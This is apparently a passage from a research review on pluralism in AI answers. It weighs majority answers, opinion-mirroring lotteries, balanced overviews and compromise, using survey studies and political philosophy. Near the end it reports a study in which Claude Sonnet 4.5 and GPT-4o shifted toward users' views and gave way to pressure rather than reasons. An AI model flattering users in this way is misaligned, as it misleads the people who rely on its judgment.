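*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite from four responses to each. One response was the default output of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

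The analysis covers two prominent disagreements in the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus self-expression. A choice counts as 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular or self-expression one, and a person's score is the average over the prompts. In every country the scores clustered around "balanced," but many people leaned toward each of the four combinations of values. Most of the disagreement was within countries rather than between them.

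The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which values each response expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

Some of the variation among people is probably due to chance. A participant's score on one scale is based on about seven choices, while a model's score averages one response to every prompt, or about three times as many. A person who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically score about 0.15 above or below 0.5. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

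### What annotators never get to choose

The models' similarity matters for training because annotators can choose only among the responses they see. Developers usually sample these responses independently. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, a set of four included a traditional response only 15 percent of the time and a survival response 30 percent of the time. If the odds were the same on every prompt, each response would have about a 4 percent chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A developer would then need 23 independent samples for a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional response. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

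Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want the reply to mention faith, and others would want secular comfort. If all four candidate replies are secular, the votes can only show which secular wording people like best. A better voting rule or more annotators could not reveal how many people wanted a religious reply.

The researchers solve this by requesting all four candidates in one call and telling the model to make them represent diverse values. Each reply can then depend on the ones before it, so one secular reply makes another less likely. With this prompt, 60 percent of sets included a traditional response and 53 percent included a survival response, although the prompt named neither value. A similar mechanism probably explains why GPT-4o could list 20 answers in the right proportions after failing to draw them one at a time.

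To test what a model can learn from each kind of candidate, the researchers trained two Llama models toward each of the four values, using prompts from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot responses. Models trained on independent candidates, even ones from 21 different models, beat the originals only about half the time. Models trained on contrasting candidates from a single model won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the training data but not whether people would like the trained models.

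Including contrasting candidate responses lets annotators make the missing comparisons, but it also changes the pool of alternatives, and therefore the Borda scores that RLHF's rewards follow. First-choice shares, the fractions of annotators who like each response best, avoid some of this problem. When annotators pick the best of four responses, their choices give these shares directly for those four.

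The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. It records who made each choice, and for 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Pooled pairwise data can't provide this information. Still, ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer a response. If the true share were 60 percent, the estimate would typically be off by about 15 points.

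### Approval from both sides of a political issue

Stray, Yang and colleagues (May 2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 divisive policy issues, including abortion and gun control. The responses answered questions taken from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Each participant gave their own position on four issues, then read one response on each without knowing which model wrote it or how. For the main measure, participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

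Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced response with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence or two on the tradeoffs.

| Response | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced response | 0.68 | 0.69 |
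| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Even lottery over the two arguments (calculated) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People approved of the balanced response almost as much as an argument for their own side, and on average they were close to neutral about arguments for the other side. For each issue, Stray and colleagues ruled out any response that had less approval from both sides than some other response, then picked the one with the most equal approval from the two sides. They picked the balanced response on 60 percent of issues and no other response on more than 15 percent.

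If a model gave each user one of the two partisan arguments at random, both sides would approve of the answers less than they do of the balanced response (last row of the table). The experiment came close to running this lottery, because participants who saw a partisan argument were about equally likely to get either one. Partisan arguments received an average rating of 0.25 or lower over seven questions, including fairness and trust, in 14 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for balanced responses. They averaged 0.75 or higher in 34 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for balanced responses.

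Mirroring an uneven split would favor the larger side over the smaller one. If 60 percent of people were on the liberal side, average approval of a proportional lottery would be 0.64 among liberals and 0.58 among conservatives. Either side would have to see its own argument about 78 percent of the time to approve of the lottery as much as it did of the balanced response.

These ratings also give a rough value for the compromise in the earlier 60/40 example. On a scale where the other side's argument is worth 0 to a person and their own side's is worth 1, the balanced response is worth about 0.78, close to the 0.8 assumed there. Maximizing Nash welfare would then select the balanced response every time unless one side had more than 78 percent of the population. This calculation treats average ratings as if they measured each person's utility, and a different zero point would change the threshold.

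The averages don't show that, on some issues, one group approved less of the balanced response than of the argument for its own side. Conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14 percent lower on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced response on school vouchers because they thought the issue doesn't have two sides.

The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the partisan arguments' ratings. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to state each argument as fact, without attributing it to supporters. A randomly chosen argument might get higher ratings if the model introduced it as one of several views. Nobody in the study knew about any lottery, so the ratings can't show how people would react to learning that another user might get the opposite answer.

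### Finding one's own view in a response

People often divide into more than two groups, so two paragraphs may not represent them all. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about values in areas such as work, religion and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how fully responses from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

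The researchers grouped people by their voting patterns and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average. They found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. A response that covered only the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second score, which weights viewpoints by size, would be 0.66.

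| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | – | 0.52 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covers it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a response that satisfied only the largest group would have. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may vary more, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The cutoff also matters because a group that averages 3.9 counts as completely unrepresented. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier.

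A lottery over one-sided answers would do poorly on this test. Suppose each answer fully represents one viewpoint and no other, and the model picks viewpoints in proportion to their support. The chance that a person's view is represented then equals their group's share, so the expected weighted score is the sum of the squared shares. That sum can't exceed the largest share, which averages 0.52. However, the score applies to single responses, so it doesn't count whether a different group is represented in the next conversation.

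Representing more views may not make a model seem neutral. People in another study had rated seven models for political slant. Of these, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but with so few models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Choosing a representative panel

A developer can also change whose preferences train a model. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this with sortition, the method organizers of citizens' assemblies use to select a panel at random under demographic quotas. From 1,394 PRISM raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's.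 They trained a third on everyone's comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn for a panel.

The researchers then asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project. Although people had supplied the training data, no person judged the answers; GPT-5.2 ranked them by how well they followed the principles. The panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8 percent of the time, while the weighted model won only 52.0 percent.

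Representativeness alone doesn't easily explain the panel model's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, yet the weighted model barely beat the one trained on the full pool. They trained a model on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The panel model also went through its smaller dataset about 20 times instead of twice. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the panel model's training so that its parameters changed by a comparable amount. However, the main comparison didn't include a panel of 145 people chosen without quotas. The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its members were in the United States, so it wasn't a sample of Americans.

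A representative panel wouldn't by itself make a model mirror public opinion, either. All three models were trained by direct preference optimization with β set to 0.1, which greatly exaggerates a modest majority no matter who is on the panel.

### Whether people would accept a lottery

No published study appears to have asked people whether they would accept a chatbot that samples its answers in proportion to public opinion. Under the standard in Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, a model can achieve distributional pluralism even if no one has said they want such a model.

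The nearest experimental evidence concerns group decisions. In *Flip a coin or vote*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) measured which decision rules people chose in a laboratory and how well the rules worked. Simple majority voting performed more reliably than the rule that theory identifies as best. An earlier version of the paper reports that people's choice of rule depended on how much they expected to gain from it. If people judge chatbots the same way, those in the minority on a question may like a proportional lottery more than those in the majority do. But participants in such experiments have a payoff at stake, whereas someone who reads an answer about gun control usually doesn't.

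Evidence about random dictatorship itself is only anecdotal. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports, from its author's personal experience, that most voters strongly dislike it. They doubt that the draw would be honest, and they object to giving minorities a chance to win. The doubt about honesty applies to chatbots too, because users can't inspect the odds or check that a company hasn't changed them.

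Theorists expect people to accept lotteries more readily when the stakes are low and the decision recurs. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) doubts that the public would accept them in major political elections but considers them more acceptable when a small group repeatedly votes on where to meet. It also notes that ancient Athens chose officials by lot. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), which tests voting methods on simulated voters, recommends lotteries mainly for everyday decisions, where wins and losses even out over time. A chatbot's randomly drawn answers would even out across the public, but not for a person who asks about abortion only once.

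## Arguments for and against answers that mirror public opinion

Philosophers and legal scholars have long argued about whether lotteries are fair, which is a separate question from whether people would accept them. They were mostly considering elections and the allocation of scarce goods, so only some of their reasoning applies to AI answers.

### Equal chances and fairness

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), an influential early paper, Broome argued that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. In his own theory, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims. A person has a claim to a good if somebody owes it to that person in particular, as parents owe their children attention.

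If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste the dose. A lottery is the next fairest option because it gives both patients the same chance, though one still goes without. We should hold one only if the benefit of using the dose outweighs the remaining unfairness.

This theory supports mirroring less than it might seem to. When claims differ in strength, each person's chance should match the relative strength of their claim, as Sharadin (2016) notes in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. But a 60 percent majority has more claims, not necessarily stronger ones. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He holds that only a coin toss would be fair, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. Neither approach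 would mirror a 60/40 split of opinion, since a coin toss would give each answer half the time and pursuing the greater good would probably mean always giving the majority's answer.

The argument for proportional odds starts from a different idea, that each person should have an equal chance of deciding. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives a qualified defense of random dictatorship, which he calls lottery voting. He imagines a society in which three quarters of the people care only about saving money and one quarter care about beauty and the environment. The society faces four decisions, on issues such as street cleaning and tree planting. Under majority rule, the economizers win all four. If a coin toss settled each decision, the smaller group would expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Under lottery voting, it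 would expect to win one.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot because nobody has to obey one, whereas the people who want trees have to live on the streets that the economizers vote for. It also isn't clear that a company owes anyone an answer that voices their opinion to somebody else. Lotteries make most sense for goods that people can't share, such as a street that either gets trees or doesn't, but a chatbot can explain two views in one answer.

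An answer that takes neither side treats both sides alike, a bit like giving the medicine to neither patient. On a question like abortion, the reader loses little, because a good overview is still useful. But an answer that refuses to choose is useless to somebody who wants a single suggestion for dinner, so the case for picking an answer at random is stronger there.

### Protection for minorities

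Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, explored a legislature in which officials fill each district's seat by drawing one ballot at random, so a candidate with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. He worried about groups that lose almost every local election, such as Black voters in mostly white districts. He thought a local majority of 51 percent wasn't entitled to win every time.

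Lottery voting would also give politicians a reason to court voters they can now ignore. In Amar's example, an incumbent with 60 percent support could try to win over another 30 percent, with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of losing half of the original supporters. The attempt would lower the incumbent's chance of reelection from 100 to 90 percent under majority rule, but raise it from 60 to 84 percent under lottery voting. If a chatbot mirrored opinion, campaigners would likewise gain something from every person they persuaded, even if their side was far from a majority.

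Saunders thinks lottery voting is worth considering only when the same minority keeps losing. Suppose a population splits 60/40 on each of ten questions. If people's positions on the questions are unrelated, the average person agrees with the majority's answer on 6 questions and with a randomly drawn person's answer on 5.2, so majority rule does better. But if the same 40 percent are in the minority every time, they never agree with the majority's answer, while they agree with a randomly drawn person's answer on about 4 of the ten questions.

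Perhaps the best argument for protecting minority views in a chatbot is that its answers can change public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues note that models often give opinionated advice, which affects users' own judgments. In a simple example, each year a random 5 percent of the population adopts whatever answer the model gives them, and everyone else's opinion stays the same. If opinion starts at 60/40 and the model always gives the majority's answer, the majority grows to 62 percent after one year and 76 percent after ten. If the model keeps mirroring current opinion, the split stays at 60/40 on average, because equal numbers of people switch in each direction. An overview of both sides could also shift opinion, since one side's case may persuade more readers, but that seems less troubling because people have read both arguments.

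### Manipulation and near-ties

Voters have no reason to lie under random dictatorship, but the same is true of majority rule when there are only two answers. A more realistic threat to a chatbot is a campaign that adds fake annotators. Suppose 1,000 annotators split 510 to 490, and somebody adds 30 fake ones to the smaller side. Under majority rule, the model's answer changes for every user. Under mirroring, the smaller side's share of answers rises from 49 to 50.5 percent. If the annotators had split 700 to 300, the same 30 fakes would change nothing under majority rule but would still raise the mirrored share from 30 to 32 percent. Mirroring limits what a small campaign can do when opinion is closely split, but it gives the campaign some effect even when one side has a clear majority.

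Kim and colleagues point out that small measurement errors can also reverse a majoritarian model's answer when opinion is nearly tied. If true support is 51 percent, a random survey of 1,000 people will put the wrong side ahead about a quarter of the time. A model that follows the survey's majority would then give everyone the less popular answer, while a mirroring model would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. Defenders of majority rule can reply that this mistake hardly matters, because nearly as many people agree with one answer as with the other.

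### The case for the majority's answer

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return the answer a majority prefers and, more generally, the Condorcet winner, which they regard as a consensus choice that best reflects the population's interests. No rule can always return the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every minority's favorite some chance of being chosen, so a developer has to choose between these two goals.

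Always giving the majority's answer pleases more people than mirroring the split. If users are a random sample of a population split 60/40, the majority's answer matches the views of 60 percent of them, while mirrored answers match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, on average. Saunders makes a similar calculation for a group in which five people always outvote the other three. Over eight decisions, majority rule gives each of the five their way every time, for a total of 40, and the three never get theirs. If the five win five decisions and the three win three, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way sometimes. Saunders prefers this second outcome because it spreads control over the decisions more fairly.

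The majority may also be more likely to be right than a randomly drawn person. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns questions with a correct answer, on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This is a powerful objection to mirroring public opinion on factual questions. But Saunders doubts that voters meet the theorem's conditions on most political questions, many of which may have no single right answer. A decision about capital punishment, for example, involves justice, mercy, deterrence and the risk of executing innocent people, which reasonable people can weigh differently.

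Defenders of majority rule also cite a theorem by Kenneth May. He proved that with two options, only majority rule always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any single vote break a tie. As Saunders observes, the theorem covers only rules without randomness. Lottery voting has looser versions of the same properties, since each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning.

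### The case for compromise

A developer could also give every user the same moderate answer. This would resemble an older way of choosing American juries that Amar describes. Local officials handpicked jurors for their moderation and wisdom, on the theory that each would represent the community's soundest values. In practice this left out many poor, nonwhite, young and female citizens, and courts came to favor juries drawn from a cross-section of the community, which are more like a model that mirrors public opinion.

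The evidence for compromise is fairly good when one answer suits both sides. Americans in the approval study by Stray and colleagues liked a balanced response better than they would have liked a random draw between two partisan arguments. But a middle position can be the worst option. Saunders notes that the usual argument for compromise assumes people like options less the farther they are from their favorite. For example, someone may want a city to pay for a whole bridge or no bridge, because half the money would buy something useless. Each side might then prefer a chance of getting everything it wants to a compromise. An overview avoids this problem because it describes the two positions without proposing a third.

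### One draw and a million draws

Amar favored lottery voting for legislatures but rejected it for governors. With many seats, the law of averages makes the whole legislature representative even if some districts elect unlikely candidates, a point *Lottery Voting* (Amar 1995) repeats. A single governor can't be a cross-section of the electorate. For a company, a chatbot that mirrors public opinion is like the legislature, since a million draws at 60/40 produce a mix very close to 60/40, but it is more like the election for governor for the person asking, who gets the result of only one draw.

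The comparison with a legislature is also incomplete. Amar wanted the members to debate bills and decide them by majority vote. If eccentric candidates won 2 percent of the votes, they might hold one seat in fifty, and the other members could outvote them. A chatbot's users each see a separate answer, so if 2 percent of a million answers express an extreme view, 20,000 people read it with no other answer beside it.

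Amar concedes that, under lottery voting, minority voters would often have to rely on legislators from other districts. The equivalent for a chatbot is telling a user that someone else received her side of the argument. Whether that is an adequate response depends on her complaint.

She might complain that the model neglects views like hers. A reasonable reply, especially over many questions, is that her views have a fair chance of being chosen. Saunders argues that a lottery gives even a minority that has lost every vote so far a real chance of winning the next one, which majority rule would deny it. If her view has 40 percent support on each of ten questions, the chance that it is never chosen in ten independent draws is only 0.6 percent. With 10 percent support, that chance is 35 percent.

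She might instead complain that she wanted help with a hard decision and got only one side of the argument. It doesn't help her that other people received different answers, or that she could have received one herself. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) criticize distributional methods for this reason in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They argue that pluralism depends on whether disagreement stays visible within a conversation, and that matching the overall distribution of answers to public opinion can't ensure this. The model could meet the complaint by adding that other views exist and how common they are, but its answer would then be close to an overview.

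### Popular falsehoods and harmful views

If 10 percent of a population believed that the Earth is flat, a model that mirrored the population would describe the Earth as flat in a tenth of its answers on the subject, which would be absurd. The best reply is that mirroring should apply only to questions without a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Saunders likewise considers lottery voting unsuitable for purely factual disputes.

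This deals with the flat Earth case, but many questions combine facts and values. Someone may support capital punishment because they think it deters murder. A developer could have the model describe the evidence on deterrence in the same way to everyone and let only the moral judgment vary. But surveys record the judgments people reached with whatever factual beliefs they had, so they don't show how opinion would divide if everyone accepted the evidence.

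Harmful views need a different reply from false ones, because a view can be harmful without being false. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would often express a harmful opinion if many people held it. Saunders considers the same problem with extremist parties. He argues that their policies are unacceptable because they are unjust, and that they would be just as unjust with majority support, so courts should be able to strike down unjust options under both lottery voting and majority rule.

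He also suggests giving no chance to options with less than about 10 percent support. Amar mentions a threshold of about 1 percent, mainly to stop citizens from voting for themselves in the hope of winning office. A threshold is a poor test of harm, because a 10 percent cutoff would keep a cruel view with 12 percent support in the lottery and exclude a thoughtful view with 5 percent.

### Whose opinions, and how people came to hold them

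Somebody must choose a population before a model can mirror its opinion. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) ask whether that population should be users worldwide, a local community, experts or historically marginalized groups. The choice matters at least as much for majority rule. Suppose 55 percent of people support a proposal in one country and 30 percent support it in another. Switching from the first country to the second would reverse every answer from a majoritarian model, but would change only a quarter of a mirroring model's answers. An overview that includes only views with substantial support also depends on the choice. Ratto and colleagues mention letting users select the population as one remedy.

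They also raise a deeper objection, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Some people have more authority than others to define what counts as knowledge or acceptable practice, and this inequality shapes the opinions that surveys record. Copying those opinions may therefore reproduce existing biases. Neutrality makes mirroring attractive, but it also leaves any such biases uncorrected. If a wealthy group's advertising had moved opinion from 50/50 to 60/40, for example, a mirroring model would do nothing to move it back.

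Ratto and colleagues propose giving weight to expertise and equity as well as to the number of people who hold each view. A lottery could do this, and Saunders notes that lottery voting is compatible with giving some people more votes. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a company that corrects public opinion for the effects of unequal power gains considerable power itself. It could limit this power by publishing the original shares next to the weighted ones, so that outsiders could see how much it had changed them.

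### Different answers to the same person

Amar rejected lottery votes on individual bills because the losers could resubmit a bill the next day and get a different result. A chatbot user can ask again within seconds. An answer with a 40 percent probability has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in five attempts, so a persistent user can usually get the answer she wants. A user who asks twice in good faith and gets opposite advice may conclude that the model has no good reason for either answer.

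A developer could reduce the problem by fixing each user's draw, so that the same question always gets the same answer. Saunders suggests a similar rule for legislation, under which nobody could reopen a decision for a certain period. Amar had already pointed out that it is hard to decide how much an old proposal must change before it counts as new. A chatbot's developer would face the same difficulty whenever a user reworded a question.

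Answers to separate questions can also conflict. One draw might favor lower taxes, another more spending on education and a third more spending on defense, when the budget allows only two of the three. Saunders shows that separate majority votes can conflict in the same way. Drawing one viewpoint for the whole conversation would make the answers more consistent, but the user would hear from only one side. A developer could do this with the reward ensembles of Halpern and colleagues by drawing one model for each conversation instead of one for each request.

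### Restricting the lottery to reasonable answers

Several of these replies assume that somebody removes bad answers before the draw. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a window of reasonable answers, like the one that defines Overton pluralism, could limit the harm from mirroring. To find the window, a developer could survey people, group their answers and ask a second set of people which groups of answers are reasonable. The developer could also rely on experts, though that is difficult for large numbers of questions, and could add restrictions for safety.

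The restriction can affect the model's answers more than the choice of lottery does. Suppose three answers have 45, 35 and 20 percent support. If the developer removes the answer with 20 percent, the first answer's probability rises to 56 percent, while removing the one with 35 percent instead raises it to 69 percent.

Neither popularity nor evidence can be the only test of whether an answer is reasonable, because a falsehood can be widely held and evidence doesn't settle disagreements about values. Ratto and colleagues ask for whom an answer has to be reasonable, and point out that what counts as reasonable changes as new views emerge and others recede.

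In a democracy, courts can exclude unjust options, but Amar was wary of relying on judges to protect minorities. Judges would have to decide which groups deserve special protection, and voters can't hold them directly accountable. Lottery voting appealed to him partly because it reduced the need for such decisions. A reasonableness test brings them back. At an AI company, employees would probably make these decisions, and unlike judges, they might not have to justify them in public.

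The company would have less discretion if it excluded only clear falsehoods and serious harms and published its criteria. An overview also leaves some views out, but its readers can see which ones it includes, while someone who receives a single answer drawn by lottery can't tell which others could have been drawn.

### Reporting the split or agreeing with the user

A developer could also have the model report how the public is divided, or let it adapt to each user's opinion. The table compares these approaches for a 60/40 split, assuming users are a random sample of the population.

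| Approach | Answers that favor the majority's view | Users who read only their own side | Users who read only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Mirroring | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Agreeing with each user | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| One answer that reports the split | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that agrees with every user produces the same overall mix of answers as one that mirrors public opinion, so a researcher who pools the answers can't tell flattery from mirroring. To distinguish them, the researcher has to check whether people with different views get different answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues criticize a model that always agrees because it reproduces the range of expressed views without challenging anyone's. In a small test on contested questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift toward the user's view and were poor at changing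 their positions in response to good reasons rather than pressure.

Adapting an answer to a particular perspective is less objectionable when the user asks for it. Someone who wants to know how a libertarian would see a tax proposal needs a model that can argue from that perspective. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this flexibility within limits, since a developer may want to exclude perspectives such as hate speech.

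Reporting the split gives everyone the same information and leaves nothing to luck. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, so that an overview doesn't make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) similarly argue that a model should write out its probability estimates for events in the world, because the probabilities it assigns to words mix what is likely to be true with what people are likely to write.

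Reporting how opinion is divided has its own limits. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often people give each answer, so the model's figures may be guesses. A figure such as "60 percent of Americans favor this" may also persuade some readers to join the majority, although it is no evidence that the majority is right. And a breakdown of opinion is of little use to someone who wants a single suggestion.

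### What different tasks call for

The best distribution of answers depends on what the user wants, as Wagner and Abend illustrate with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as human authors would. A model that predicts the next toss should always choose heads, which is right 70 percent of the time. Choosing heads at random with a probability of 70 percent would be right only 58 percent of the time. If someone asks how the coin behaves, the model should say that it lands heads 70 percent of the time.

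| Task | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Simulating a survey | Match the population's answers |
| Suggesting a name or a meal | Vary the answers, within the user's needs |
| Advising on a moral dilemma | Explain the main considerations and views |
| Answering a factual question | Give the best-supported answer and state any uncertainty |

A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey wants to know the distribution of opinion, so an accurate model mirrors it. Most of the objections to mirroring don't apply here, because the simulation should include people who believe falsehoods and the researcher sees the whole distribution instead of one randomly drawn answer. The choice of which population to mirror still matters, but the researcher makes it openly.

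Names and meals come closest to the conditions in which Saunders thinks lottery voting works well, such as a group of friends choosing a restaurant, because the stakes are small and no option is terrible. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling for stories, images and recommendations, where models tend to repeat the same few answers. But people need variety here, and the probabilities don't have to match public opinion. Someone who asks for an unusual name wants one that few others would suggest, and someone with a nut allergy needs a meal without nuts.

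Mirroring is much harder to defend for moral dilemmas. A person deciding whether to move a parent into a nursing home may ask only once, and a randomly chosen verdict would tell her little about her own situation. Sorensen and colleagues argue that seeing several judgments encourages people to deliberate instead of accepting the first answer. If she still wants a recommendation, the model can base it on her circumstances and values and mention that reasonable people would disagree.

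For a factual question, the model should give the best-supported answer every time, however many people believe something else. If the evidence is uncertain, the model can state the uncertainty in the answer, so that every reader learns about it.
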